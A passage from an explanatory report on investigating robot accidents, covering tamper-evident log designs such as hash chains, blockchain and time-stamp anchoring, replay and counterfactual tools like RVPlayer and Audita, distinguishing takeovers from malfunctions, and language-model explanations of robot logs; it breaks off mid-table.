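The computing load was modest for a server with six processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. Recording and other user programs used around 30 per cent of the processor with every method. Memory use differed between methods by at most half a gigabyte, and the recorder sent no more than 0.2 megabytes a second over the network. The protected methods wrote about as much to disk as plain recording, or less. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues consider this an advantage of the protected methods, but missing messages may explain part of the saving.

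A small robot would have less computing power to spare than this server. The researchers also simulated the blockchain, using Ganache, a program that emulates Ethereum for developers, so the tests involved no real fees and none of the delays of a public network. The group later released a software library for the same purpose, uleroboticsgroup's *BCubed (Blockchain-based Black Box)*, which warns users that it has been tested only in simulated blockchain environments and that real ones may charge them.

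### The messages outside the León chain

The algorithm used by Fernández-Becerra and colleagues hashes a message only if its number is a multiple of the interval for its topic. Most of the data is left out of the chain, so the algorithm does not support their conclusion that the system "guarantees data immutability". Elsewhere they are more careful and claim only that altering the *selected* messages changes the final hash.

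Even the method that sets an interval for each topic leaves long gaps. The gaps below are calculated from the published intervals and each topic's average rate.

| Topic | Messages in the chain | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Speed commands | 1 in 15 | 0.8 seconds |
| Camera pictures | 1 in 50 | 2.0 seconds |
| Laser scans | 1 in 100 | 2.1 seconds |
| Positions of the robot's parts | 1 in 1,000 | 2.6 seconds |
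| Steps in the decision program | 1 in 10 | 3.6 seconds |
| Estimated position in the building | 1 in 10 | 5.2 seconds |

Across all topics, fewer than one message in 100 enters the chain.

Suppose the robot hit a person at 1.5 metres per second, and the recorder hashed the 15th and 30th speed commands. Someone could change commands 16 to 29 to 0.5 metres per second. The checking program would hash the same messages as before and find every hash on the blockchain. The robot would have travelled more than a metre during those 14 commands.

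The forger would still face some difficulties. A long edit would leave an original command of 1.5 metres per second at every 15th place, which might look odd. Deleting one command would move all the later ones up a place, so the program would hash different messages and the check would fail. The forger would therefore have to replace an intruder's commands with harmless ones instead of deleting them. The altered speeds would also have to match the robot's recorded movement, although nearly all of those messages are outside the chain too.

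The project's README, the introductory file published with its code, does not describe any separate protection for the skipped messages. In a copy at ecosyste.ms' *immutable_explainable_bbr*, the sample output of the program that rebuilds the chain lists nine hashes, and the ninth is identical to the first. This casts doubt on the chain itself, because each hash in a true SHA-256 chain depends on all the earlier ones, which makes a repeat practically impossible. The repeat could have occurred if the program combined every message with the same starting value and one message came up twice, or if someone pasted the sample together from separate runs.

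Someone could help settle the matter by altering a recording in several ways, running the checking program and counting how many of the changes it detects. The 108 runs measured missing messages and computing load, but not how many alterations the program detected. Until somebody publishes such a test, the León results are evidence only that a robot can hash some of its messages with little computing load, not that an investigator could rely on the whole file.

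### Putting every message in the chain

*Black Block Recorder*, published years before the León system, avoids the gaps by putting every message into a chain. Its software saves effort by publishing only some of the hashes. White and colleagues explain that publishing fewer hashes does not weaken the detection of changes, but makes it harder to tell where in the log a change occurred. If the recorder publishes one hash a second, a failed check narrows the alteration down to one second of messages.

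The formula differs slightly from León's:

*h*ᵢ = HMAC(*h*ᵢ₋₁, Msgᵢ)

HMAC is a message authentication code built from a hash function, and the previous hash serves as its key. Each topic has its own chain, so the recorder can process several topics at once. A further chain links the names and starting values of all the topics. If a maker hands over the laser scans but withholds the speed commands, for example, investigators can see from the anchored hashes that a speed topic existed.

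The design also divides control of the log. The recorder runs in an *enclave*, a protected part of the processor that other programs should not be able to read, and keeps its private key there. The robot has a separate key, and every batch of hashes needs both signatures, so an intruder who has stolen only the robot's key cannot add false entries. The owner or the recorder can permanently close a log, for instance after a suspected break-in, which makes a stolen key less useful.

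White and colleagues compared the recorder with the standard ROS 2 recording software on a computer with a 2.6-gigahertz processor. The recorder lost about as many messages as the standard software until the work took up a full processor core. The test messages were 1 to 100 kilobytes, while each camera picture in the León simulation was about a megabyte, so the result does not show how well the recorder would record that camera's pictures.

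Still, a recorder can probably hash everything. The León topics produce about 28 megabytes a second, and one core of a modern processor can usually run SHA-256 on several hundred megabytes a second. White and colleagues identified signing as the main cryptographic bottleneck, and a recorder can do less of it by publishing less often.

They also estimated the network traffic for a small research robot that records 20 topics and 1,000 messages a second. Publishing every hash, in batches once a second, would take about 400 kilobits a second. Publishing one hash per topic per second would take about 110. A hash with its index number is 36 bytes, but a signed transaction is at least 629, so signing accounts for most of the 110 kilobits.

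The León group could adopt this approach by changing one step. The recorder would hash every message and use the interval for each topic to determine which hashes to publish. The group's current adjustable method would send about 16,000 hashes an hour to Ethereum and still leave most messages unprotected. With a complete chain for all topics, publishing one hash a minute would protect every message up to the last anchor.

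### Changing keys and hash trees

Another way to protect old records from an intruder is to keep changing the recorder's key. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces this method to the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, who published it in 1999. In a simple version, the recorder uses key *k*ᵢ to compute an authentication code for record *i*. It then computes the next key,

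*k*ᵢ₊₁ = SHA-256(*k*ᵢ),

and destroys the old one. An intruder who breaks in at record 1,000 finds only the current key. Since nobody can run SHA-256 backwards, the intruder cannot work out the earlier keys or forge codes for earlier records. Cryptographers call this property *forward integrity*.

Checking the log requires the first key, and anyone who has that key can forge the entire log. The method therefore protects against an outside intruder but not against a maker that kept a copy of the key. An independent investigator would have to hold the first key from the day the robot entered service. White and colleagues also point out that in some designs, the recorder commits in advance to a future key and may be unable to resume the log if the robot's battery dies before the key is saved.

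A *Merkle tree* lets someone check one record without reading the others. The recorder hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing until one hash remains. It anchors this last hash, called the root. To prove that a picture was in the log, the hospital supplies the picture and the hashes that combine with it on the way up to the root. For a log of about a million records, the proof needs 20 of these hashes, or 640 bytes.

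A hash tree could protect bystanders' privacy by letting a court verify the two seconds of pictures around a collision without seeing the patients the robot passed earlier. With a chain of which only the last hash is anchored, the checker needs every message, including all those pictures. But if a tree grows as records arrive, each addition takes more work as the log gets longer, while adding to a chain always takes the same amount. White and colleagues therefore chose chains, since a robot has less computing power than the people who audit it. A recorder could combine the two by chaining messages as they arrive and building a tree once a minute.

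Deleting personal data can also break the chain. If a patient asks the hospital to erase her picture and the chain was computed from the picture itself, the chain will no longer pass the check. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what AI agents do, addresses this conflict between the right to erasure and a permanent record, and points to special hash functions that allow authorised changes. A simpler solution is to chain the hash of each picture instead of the picture. The hospital can then delete the picture and keep its hash, so that the chain remains valid and shows where something is missing. The hospital would need its own records to show whether it had a good reason for the deletion.

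### Protected hardware

Hardware can make the log harder to alter. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a separate recorder with its own power supply, which records the robot's data without interfering with it. If the recorder accepts no commands from the robot's main computer, an intruder cannot use root access on that computer to erase the recorder's memory. But the hospital still has the recorder in its building and can open, replace or lose it.

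An enclave protects the recorder's key from someone who controls the rest of the computer. However, security researchers have extracted secrets from several commercial enclaves. Write-once memory, which nobody can overwrite, would be stronger, but White and colleagues rejected it as too expensive for mass-produced robots that generate so much data. Their objection is weaker if the memory holds only hashes, because one 36-byte entry a second comes to about 1.1 gigabytes a year. The owner could still swap the chip, so the hashes would need anchoring.

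Anchored hashes do not preserve the messages themselves. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues write that the distributed blockchain assures availability, but this is true only of the hashes, because the recording exists only in a file. If the hospital destroys the file, investigators can prove that a recording existed but cannot find out what was in it. Preventing that requires a second copy, perhaps encrypted and held by someone else, which carries the same privacy risks as any archive of such pictures.

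### Whether a blockchain adds anything

The outside party that receives the hashes can be a time-stamping authority instead of a blockchain. This is a company or public body that returns a signed statement of each hash and the time. The internet standard RFC 3161 sets out how to do this. The authority never sees the recording, and anyone can check its signature later.

The argument for a blockchain is that users need not trust any such authority. In *Blockchain technology for mobile multi-robot systems*, Dorigo, Pacheco and colleagues argue that people who do not trust each other can still trust the information a blockchain holds. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes blockchain anchoring for software agents, points out that a cloud provider's log protection fails if the provider is a party to the dispute, and that time-stamping services also rely on an authority. A robot's maker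 often runs its cloud service, which is a good reason not to let the maker hold the hashes, but this does not rule out an authority with no connection to the maker or the hospital.

Supporters also disagree about which kind of blockchain to use. White and colleagues rejected Bitcoin and other public networks because of their fees and chose a permissioned blockchain, on which only approved members can confirm entries. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues prefer a public one because the members of a closed network could collude to recompute its blocks. Both objections have merit. If the approved members are all robot makers, an injured visitor has little more reason to trust them than to trust a single maker. White and colleagues also warn that people may lose trust in the network if it has few members or one dominates.

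An accident investigator needs to know that one robot's log has not changed since a certain time. The computers in a blockchain must also agree on a single order for everyone's entries, which prevents people from spending the same digital coin twice. Investigators rarely need that order, because it seldom matters whether another hospital's robot sent its hash just before or just after the robot under investigation.

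Blockchains also provide weaker evidence of time than a time-stamping authority, which signs the time. White and colleagues note that blockchains preserve the order of events but do not guarantee exactly when each one happened. For most accidents, a delay of a minute would be harmless, because the aim is to secure the log before anyone has a reason to change it.

A blockchain protects against an authority that colludes with the hospital, gets hacked or goes out of business. A cheaper way to reduce those risks is to send the same hash to two or three independent bodies, such as a commercial time-stamping service, the hospital's insurer and a regulator. A forger would then need the help of all of them. The parties already have to accept some authority, because a court or regulator will judge the case.

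For a hospital robot, a complete chain anchored with several independent bodies would give most of the benefit of a blockchain with less cost and complexity. A blockchain makes more sense where rival companies' robots share a site or a fleet crosses borders, and the parties cannot agree on anyone to hold the hashes. Even there, the evidence for using one is limited. As of early 2024, Dorigo and colleagues found only preliminary proofs of concept for coordinating and securing groups of robots with smart contracts. They expect blockchain delays to confine most uses to high-level decisions and security-critical tasks.

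### Records that were false from the start

All these methods can show that a record has not changed since the recorder hashed it, but not that the record was true. Suppose an intruder publishes false laser scans of an empty corridor while the robot drives into a visitor. The recorder stores the scans, adds them to the chain and anchors the hash within a minute. Every later check will succeed even though the log is wrong. A log can also be unaltered but wrong because a dirty sensor missed someone or a stranger used the pharmacist's stolen password.

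The recorder's clock can also be wrong. An anchor proves that a record existed by a certain time, but the record could be older. To establish an earliest time, the recorder can regularly add to the chain an unpredictable number that an outside body has just published. Any record that follows the number in the chain must have been added after the number was published and before the next anchor, whatever the recorder's clock showed.

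Chaining still makes the log harder to falsify. A hospital that wants a false record has to create it before the next anchor, usually before it knows who was hurt or which details will matter.

To reduce the risk of recording false data, *Black Block Recorder* takes messages directly from the programs that produce them and uses ROS 2's security features to check who sent each one. An intruder who controlled the laser scanner's program could still send false scans. A recorder with its own accelerometer would have at least one measurement that did not pass through the robot's software. If the accelerometer registered a jolt while the scans showed an empty corridor, investigators would have reason to doubt the scans, even though every hash was correct.

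## How investigators work out the cause

After a delivery robot knocks down a visitor in a hospital corridor, investigators must first preserve the evidence. They then put the surviving records in order, list the possible causes and test each one. Most of these steps would be familiar to investigators of factory or railway accidents. With a robot, investigators can sometimes also rerun the accident in a simulator with one thing changed.

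### From the scene to a timeline

A robot left running keeps overwriting its oldest data, and an intruder who is still connected can delete files. But switching it off erases its temporary memory, which may hold the only copy of an intruder's program. A reasonable compromise is to cut the robot's network links, copy its memory and storage, compute a hash of each copy, and only then turn it off. Investigators also need the cloud provider's logs, footage from the corridor cameras, and records from lifts and doors, all of which other people may delete on their own schedules. *Forensic Investigation in Robots* (2024), which covers robots that run ROS, calls for more tools to do this work.

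The clocks in these records rarely agree, and a difference of a few seconds can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose the robot's log puts the collision at 14:03:07, and the hospital server's log shows that it sent the robot a "resume" command at 14:03:09. The command seems to have come after the collision. But the server had also sent a routine job at 13:50:00, which the robot logged as arriving at 13:49:56. If the network delay was short, the robot's clock was about four seconds slow. The collision therefore happened at about 14:03:11 by the server's clock, two seconds after the command.

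One shared event gives the difference between two clocks at one moment. A second, hours earlier or later, shows whether the difference is growing.

The timeline must also allow for programs that publish messages at different rates. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024), a tool for analysing driverless-car accidents, divides a recording into frames of 0.08 seconds. If a program published nothing during a frame, the tool reuses that program's last message. Each frame therefore has one row of data, but a car travelling at 39 kilometres an hour covers almost 0.9 metres in that time.

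### Listing rival explanations

Once investigators have a timeline, they can write down what they would expect to find if each explanation were true. In The Next Web's *How to investigate when a robot causes an accident* (2022), Keri Grieman divides causes into internal ones, such as a robot failing to recognise a voice command, and external ones, such as damage to a sensor. Some accidents combine the two, as when a robot trips on a carpet because it was not designed for carpets. Grieman worked on RoboTIPS, the British research project that developed the ethical black box.

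For the collision in the corridor, the list might start like this:

| Explanation | What investigators would expect | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Another robot of the same model fails when given the same inputs | An intruder changed a setting on both robots |
| Misuse | An authorised user gave a command that the instructions forbid | Someone stole the user's password |
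| Human error | An authorised user gave a permitted command at the wrong moment | A delayed video picture misled the user |
| Takeover | Nobody authorised can account for a command, program or setting | The maker carried out maintenance without recording it |

An incident may have more than one cause. For example, an intruder might send the robot down the corridor too fast, and a worn brake might then prevent it from stopping.

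### The exoskeleton investigation

RoboTIPS staged a series of mock accidents to find out how such an investigation would work. In the best documented one, introduced earlier and staged at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024, "Paul" scuffles with his supervisor "Mike" and later collapses in a powered suit. Winfield and colleagues used volunteers because crash-test dummies and simulated people cannot give witness statements.

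Six people took part in the story: Paul, Mike, a second supervisor, a senior manager, a paramedic and a representative of the suit's maker. The organisers told the witnesses only about their own roles, so that the events would be new to them. Paul knew the whole plan, for his own safety. Nobody had lines to learn. The two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved.

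The investigators inspected the scene and the suit, interviewed everyone, and then examined the recorder's data. They realised from the interviews that there had been two accidents.

In the scenario, Mike fell and hurt his back in the scuffle. He accused Paul of using the suit's extra strength to push him. Paul denied it and said Mike had been trying to throw him off balance. The recorder's incomplete data supported Paul's account, but the investigators could not rule out a push.

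Paul's fall also produced conflicting accounts. Paul said the box fell on him and the suit stopped him from raising his hands to protect his face. The senior manager thought Paul was still upset and had made a wrong movement. The paramedic could not move Paul's injured arm because the suit was so stiff. The recorder stored muscle data and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. The sudden zeros described earlier pointed to a loss of power, which explained the stiff arm and supported Paul's account over the manager's.

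The organisers had disconnected the power themselves, so they knew this finding was correct. Investigators can rarely check a finding this way in real cases. But the published findings do not include a cause for the power failure. A flat battery, a loose cable or sabotage could have produced the same zeros.

The investigators also concluded that the power failed while Paul was lifting a box. In staging the accident, the organisers had cut the power when he was not moving one, for safety. The mismatch suggests that the investigators took the timing from the story rather than the data. The elbow torque just before the zeros might have shown whether his arms were under load. But neither investigator specialised in exoskeletons, and both found the data hard to interpret. They asked for a tool that could plot the values over time or animate them.

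The investigators' confidence about the scuffle is "reasonable" in the version of the paper in Oxford's repository, apparently an earlier draft by Winfield and colleagues, and "low" in the other version. The evidence is the same in both, so the rating was a matter of judgement.

Afterwards the investigators said they should have examined the data before the interviews, because they could have asked more pointed questions. They also saw a danger in starting with the data. A log can be persuasive even though it records only part of what happened, and investigators who have formed a theory from it may listen less carefully to witnesses.

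The exercise cannot show how much the recorder improved the investigation, because no second team investigated the same accident without it. The scenario also assumed a helpful manufacturer, with a member of the project team playing its representative. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had co-written the project's earlier paper on investigating robot accidents. Nobody in the scenario hid evidence or altered the log, so the exercise did not test the situation that the protections in the previous section are meant for.

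### Replaying an accident

The Bristol investigators could not repeat Paul's fall with the power on. If engineers can model a robot's movements, investigators can approximate a repeat in software.

The simplest method is to play the recorded messages back into the robot's programs, but this may not reproduce the failure. Sakib, Kim and colleagues (2023) explain in a conference poster that messages in a replayed ROS recording can arrive with different delays or go missing. Their tool, RoboDbg, records the messages as each program receives them, and they reported an average replay accuracy of 95 per cent in a preliminary test. Alt, Picklum and colleagues (2025), in *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs*, also record the robot's internal model of its surroundings, though they built their system for laboratory experiments.

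Playing back recorded messages stops working once an investigator changes something. If the robot had turned left instead of right, its camera would have taken different pictures, which the recording does not contain. To answer a "what if" question, the investigator needs a simulator that can compute what would have happened next.

### Changing one factor

*RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) describes the best documented method of this kind. The researchers built it mainly for drones and small wheeled vehicles, and their opening example is a package delivery drone.

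An attacker sends a drone a command that raises a control setting from 0.6 to 5.7. The setting determines how strongly the drone corrects its horizontal speed. For several days nothing happens, because the drone flies mostly straight and turns gently. Then it makes a sharp turn in a strong gust, overcorrects and crashes. By then the operator has sent many legitimate commands, so the harmful one is hard to spot.

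RVPlayer first needs to separate the effect of the wind from the effect of the motors. It uses a mathematical model of the drone, fitted to data from normal flights, to predict how the drone should move in still air. The difference between the measured and predicted motion is the estimated disturbance:

*d* = measured rate of change − predicted rate of change

If the model predicts that the motors will accelerate the drone northwards at 2 metres per second squared, but it accelerates at only 1.2, the disturbance is −0.8. The recorder does not need a wind gauge, because this number combines the effects of everything the model leaves out, including wind. The recorder stores data more often when the prediction is poor and less often when it is good, which cut storage use by more than 90 per cent in normal operation.

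To replay the flight, a simulator repeats these steps many times a second:

1. Carry out any recorded command that is due.
2. Look up the latest disturbance and add it to the simulated acceleration.
3. Calculate the next position and speed.
4. At regular intervals, correct the simulated position using the recorded one.

Because the wind is now separate from the motors, investigators can change a command without changing the wind, or remove the wind and keep the commands.

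| Change to the replay | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Crash |
| Cancel the attacker's change | No crash |
| Cancel an unrelated change | Crash |
| Remove the wind | No crash |

The crash required both the altered setting and the wind. Investigators would normally focus on the setting, because a delivery drone should be able to turn in a gust, and this one could have before the change.

A real log may contain dozens of commands, so testing every combination would take too long. RVPlayer uses a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of changes, keeps the most successful and combines them into new sets. It looks for the smallest set that prevents the crash, lets the drone complete its mission and leaves the flight before the accident unchanged. The last two conditions rule out preventing the crash by simply switching the drone off.

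An earlier tool, MAYDAY, works backwards through the drone's control programs to find the one that first went wrong. In this example, it identifies the program that controls position, although the attacker had altered the one that controls velocity. Choi and colleagues explain that all the control programs looked abnormal within a tenth of a second. They consider MAYDAY very effective at its intended purpose of finding bugs in control software.

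### How accurate the replays were

Choi and colleagues tested RVPlayer on 1,194 attacks and report that it found the cause of every one without a false accusation. But the researchers built 1,146 of these attacks, all on the position sensors of driverless cars, from just five recorded journeys. The other 48 involved drones or small wheeled vehicles. The attacks were also of types that RVPlayer was designed to diagnose, and the researchers assumed that nobody had adapted them to evade it.

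A smaller but more natural test used three real drones. They made 18 flights over an urban area, in winds of up to 12 miles an hour or with interference that the researchers added to the satellite positioning signal. Five flights strayed more than a metre off course, which counted as an accident. RVPlayer correctly traced all five to the positioning signal.

The researchers also checked whether the simulator's "what if" flights matched real ones. They flew a drone around a square while changing three settings, then flew it again with some of the changes left out, five times for each combination. The simulated flights stayed close to the real ones. This is better evidence than a replay of the original accident because it tests the altered runs that investigators rely on. However, the test covered only one route in a light breeze.

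Across all the vehicles and missions, the average position error was under 0.73 metres, which is small enough to explain why a drone left its course by several metres. In a hospital corridor, an error of that size could make a collision look like a near miss in a replay, so investigators would need a more accurate model to decide whether a different speed would have spared the visitor.

### Driverless cars

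A car's surroundings are harder to replay than the wind around a drone, because the car must interpret and respond to other vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the scene from the recorded positions of the car and the objects around it, then changes the surroundings and the software separately.

In one example, a driverless car stops without warning inside a roundabout, where another car could hit it from behind. Investigators remove one object at a time from a simulation of the scene. When they remove a red truck ahead, the car no longer stops. The car uses a model to estimate from camera images how likely it is that it needs to brake, and it brakes when the estimate exceeds 0.1. The truck, which looks a little like a red light, raises the estimate to about 0.2. With the truck back in the scene, raising the threshold to 0.5 prevents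 the stop, but raising the car's speed limit does not.

Apollo, a widely used driving system, has more than 1,100 settings, so investigators have to narrow the search. ROCAS compares the internal messages from the run with the truck to those from the run without it, finds the module where they first differ, and searches only that module's settings. Feng and colleagues report that ROCAS identified the responsible setting across 144 simulated accidents of 12 types.

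In this test, calling something "responsible" means only that changing it would have prevented the accident. People still have to decide whether the change would have been an improvement. A threshold of 0.5 would have avoided this stop, but it might also make the car drive through a real red light. An engineer could just as well blame the model for confusing a truck with a traffic light.

ACAV, a tool from Sun and colleagues, cuts the recording of an accident down to the relevant seconds and checks each frame against rules for safe driving, without rerunning the accident. In one example, it shortens a 17-second recording to four seconds. The car had overtaken one vehicle at a junction because it failed to predict the path of another. By the time it predicted that path correctly, it was less than 14 metres from the second vehicle and travelling at 39 kilometres an hour.

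ACAV found at least one cause in 93.64 per cent of 110 recorded accidents, all from a simulator, but this figure does not show how often the cause was correct. To measure accuracy, the researchers planted known faults in the driving software and analysed 1,206 resulting accidents. ACAV correctly identified the cause in 96.44 per cent of those due to prediction errors and 85.73 per cent of those due to planning errors. Real accidents may have causes other than the kinds of faults planted in this test.

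### When either fault would have been enough

In all these methods, investigators ask a version of whether the harm would have happened without a given fault. Lawyers call this the *but-for* test. It works when every fault was necessary for the harm, as with the drone's setting and the gust, but fails when two faults were present and each would have been enough on its own.

The delivery robot from the earlier calculation moves at 1 metre per second towards a visitor who walks at 1.6. Normally it reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3. In this example, a bad update has slowed its reaction to 0.5 seconds, and worn brakes have doubled its stopping time and braking distance. The table shows the combined distance the robot and the visitor would travel before the robot stops.

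| Reaction | Brakes | Combined distance | Collision if they start 1.3 metres apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Good | 0.89 m | No |
| Slow | Good | 1.93 m | Yes |
| Normal | Worn | 1.52 m | Yes |
| Slow | Worn | 2.56 m | Yes |

The last row shows what happened. Correcting only the robot's slow reaction time would not have prevented it from hitting the visitor, and neither would repairing only its worn brakes. Under the but-for test, therefore, neither the software supplier nor the hospital's maintenance team caused the collision, although the robot would have stopped in time if both had done their jobs.

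Sometimes either of two faults would have caused a collision on its own, which philosophers and lawyers call *overdetermination*. Correcting only one fault would not have prevented the collision, so investigators also need to consider what would have happened if both had been corrected. If that would have prevented the collision, both faults are part of the cause.

The starting distance matters too. If the visitor had been 2.2 metres away, neither fault alone would have caused a collision, but the two together would have. Correcting either one would then have prevented the collision, so both would have counted as causes under the but-for test.

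### How Audita grades responsibility

The audit system that Du and Chen propose for groups of robots, Audita, turns this reasoning into a number. It looks for the smallest set of actions whose removal would have prevented the harm, and grades each action in the set as

*ρ* = 1 / (*n* + *w*)

Here *n* is the number of actions in the set, and *w* is the number of other facts that the test must hold fixed at their actual values. In the example with two sufficient faults, *n* is 2 and *w* is 0, so each fault gets a grade of ½. If the visitor starts 2.2 metres away, each fault is a complete set by itself, so each gets a grade of 1.

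The grades need not add up to one. In one example from the paper, two planning programs each propose an unsafe plan, a third program passes the command on, and a robot carries it out. Each planner gets ½. The third program and the robot each get 1, because stopping either would have prevented the harm, although Audita also marks them as having only relayed the instruction. The four grades total 3, so an insurer that wanted to divide a bill would need a separate rule to set each party's share.

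Audita reports blame separately from the grade, stating which duties applied and whether anyone breached them. A high grade does not mean blame, because a robot can be a cause of an injury while following every rule. A supervisor can also break a rule without affecting the outcome. In one test, changing the rules but not the facts reversed the finding on blame in 69.8 per cent of cases.

Audita also checks whether a command took effect. Suppose two programs order a robot to speed up before an accident, but a lock prevents the second order from reaching the motors. The text of the log could be the same as if both orders had worked. Only a record of what each command did to the robot would show that the second had no part in the accident.

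Du and Chen tested Audita on more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility with several robots. Its grades matched the correct ones exactly, including in the overdetermined cases, where a method that removed one command at a time gave both causes a grade of zero. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame. Language models judging the same accidents named a culprit every time, even though the instructions allowed the answer "none".

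The perfect score is good evidence that Audita works as intended, because the researchers calculated the correct answers with separate code. However, they defined those answers with the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses, so the score does not show whether a court or an injured person would accept the grades. The only other test of the full method used language models solving school maths problems, and neither test involved a physical robot.

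The researchers based their simulated incidents on 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from American workplaces. They state that the records contain no overdetermined case. Whenever several things went wrong, all of them were needed for the harm. The overdetermined cases in the test come from legal and philosophical writing.

This suggests that the but-for test would have been adequate for most robot accidents so far. However, 42 records are too few to establish how rare the exceptions are, and investigators who stop at the first sufficient fault would not record a second. Omissions are a more pressing problem: in 11 of the 42 cases, someone had failed to provide or use a safeguard, and in another seven, a machine started unexpectedly during maintenance, much like in the deaths described earlier. An investigator who checks only the commands in a log will miss a failure to send a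 stop command.

### Telling a takeover from a malfunction

Finding the cause does not always reveal whether there was an attack. The drone crashed because someone changed a setting from 0.6 to 5.7. A technician who meant to type 0.57 and misplaced the decimal point would have caused the same crash. To tell an attack from a mistake, investigators need to know which account sent the command, from where, and whether anyone had a reason to change the setting that day.

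If an intruder could write to the log, its entries may be false. One useful test is to run an untouched copy of the robot's software on the recorded inputs and compare its behaviour with that of the software on the robot.

| Result | Likely explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The clean copy repeats the harmful action, and the inputs match outside evidence | A fault in the design or training | Try another robot of the same model |
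| The clean copy repeats the action, but the inputs contradict outside evidence | A failed sensor or false sensor data | Test the sensor and look for other signals nearby |
| Only the installed copy repeats the action | An altered program or setting, or a damaged file | Compare files with the maker's signed release |
| Neither copy repeats the action | A command from elsewhere, an inexact replay or an altered log | Examine the network and cloud records |

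None of these results proves an attack, because each has an innocent explanation as well. They do tell investigators where to look next.

Choi and colleagues start from where the drone crashed, because an intruder in its software cannot change that afterwards. They replay the log and treat it as clean if the replay ends at the real crash site. If it ends somewhere else, they suspect *spoofing*, which means feeding a sensor false data. They then compare the satellite positions with the crash site, use whatever passes that check to test the motion sensors, and continue until they find the false readings.

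Investigators can also estimate when the spoofing began. Suppose an attacker makes the satellite position drift by 0.5 metres per second, and the drone records its position 10 times a second. The growing position error is hard to distinguish from the natural drift of the motion sensors. But the speed at which the error grows jumps by 0.5 metres per second between two samples, which is an acceleration of 0.5 × 10 = 5 metres per second squared. That spike stands out from the sensors' small errors and marks the start of the attack.

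The method identifies which sensor was wrong but not why. In the 18 real flights, it correctly traced the problem to a degraded satellite signal, which tall buildings can cause without any attacker. If two sensors give false readings, there may be nothing reliable left to check the others against. The method also assumes that the intruder cannot edit the log directly. An intruder who could might write a false flight that ends at the right spot.

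Audita's signed messages would expose some of these edits. When Du and Chen added forged entries to an unsigned log, the analysis blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials, but the same forgeries had no effect on the signed version. Deleting entries made the result less certain, but the deletion could still be detected. If someone removes one of two commands that were each sufficient, the grade of the other becomes a range from ½ to 1. All this assumes that nobody has stolen a signing key, because Audita would attribute an intruder's commands to the stolen key's rightful owner.

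The best outside evidence therefore comes from systems that the intruder could not have reached by the same route. For the hospital robot, this could include:

- corridor camera footage, which shows how the robot really moved
- lift and door records, which give its location at known times
- the Wi-Fi router's list of connected devices, which may include a stranger's laptop
- hashes of the log that an independent body received before the accident
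- the robot's resting place and the height of the visitor's bruises

The maker's cloud log is valuable evidence if the intruder got in over Bluetooth, but much weaker if the intruder controlled the cloud service or the maker itself is under suspicion.

If these sources contradict the robot's log, the log is wrong. A takeover can cause this, but so can a broken sensor or a slow clock. The evidence for a takeover is strong when investigators can also show how someone got in and that this happened before the harmful command. If the router has deleted its connection records, investigators may have to report that both a takeover and a malfunction remain possible.

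## How logs are turned into explanations for non-experts

The visitor with the broken wrist could obtain the delivery robot's log and still not learn why the robot hit her. A typical message from the León robot contains a sixteen-number identifier, a time in seconds and nanoseconds, and "status=2", which means the robot is driving towards a goal. The León robot records about 35,000 messages a minute.

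Non-experts depend on someone else to explain a robot's log. A nurse may need to know whether the ward can use the robot again that afternoon, while a court must decide whether the evidence rules out other causes of an incident. They may be unable to spot a mistake in the explanation. The explanation has usually come from an expert witness, but it can now come from a language model.

### From messages to an answer

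Fernández-Becerra and colleagues built such a translator for the recordings of their simulated hospital robot. It starts with a filter that turns messages on six topics into time-stamped sentences, such as "Navigation to the goal number 1 is in progress."

The filter also infers events that no message records. The robot's software normally plans the shortest route, so a sudden increase in the length of the planned path suggests an obstacle. The researchers say laser scans can support this inference, but their published outline of the filter has no step for reading them.

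The system then divides the sentences into short passages and converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way and looks for the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness between a question *q* and a passage *p* is

similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|),

which approaches 1 as the two lists point in the same direction.

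Finally, a language model receives the question and the closest passages, and writes an answer. Engineers call this method *retrieval-augmented generation*. The León group ran a small version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, on their own server.

### One question, step by step

In the hardest León scenario, an obstacle blocks the only door to the robot's first goal. A nurse might ask why the robot canceled that goal. The log entries below are invented but modeled on the kinds of message the filter reads.

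| Time | Message | Sentence from the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Goal 1 has status 2 | Navigation to goal 1 is in progress |
| 10:00:24 | Path-planning step changes from running to failed | The robot could not compute a path |
| 10:00:25 | Recovery step starts | The robot is trying to recover |
| 10:00:58 | Path-planning step fails again | The robot could not compute a path |
| 10:01:00 | Goal 1 has status 6 | Navigation to goal 1 has been aborted |

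The rule about longer paths may not help here, because a blocked door can leave the robot with no second path to measure. The answer then depends on the messages from the robot's decision program, which record each step it tries.

If the search finds the right passages, the model might answer, "The robot cancelled its first goal because an obstacle blocked its path." This answer happens to be correct, but the log entries support only part of it.

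None of the five entries records an obstacle. The planner would also have failed if a dirty lidar had falsely detected a wall, if the robot's position estimate had been wrong, or if an intruder had altered the map.

The nurse's word "cancel" is also misleading. In ROS 2, status 5 means the robot dropped a goal because a person or another program requested it, while status 6 means the navigation software aborted the goal on its own. A real cancellation might have come from a remote operator or an intruder, so an investigator would need to know whether the goal was canceled or aborted.

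A better answer would be: "Nobody cancelled the goal. The robot gave up at 10:01:00 after failing twice to find a path, and these entries do not show why it found none." This answer is less satisfying, but the log supports every part of it.

### How the answers scored

Fernández-Becerra and colleagues asked the system 16 questions in each of their three scenarios. They asked each question six times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. GPT-4, a stronger model, compared the 288 answers with reference answers and marked each one right or wrong. The researchers report that at least 75 per cent were right in every scenario, though accuracy varied more between types of question.

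| Type of question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
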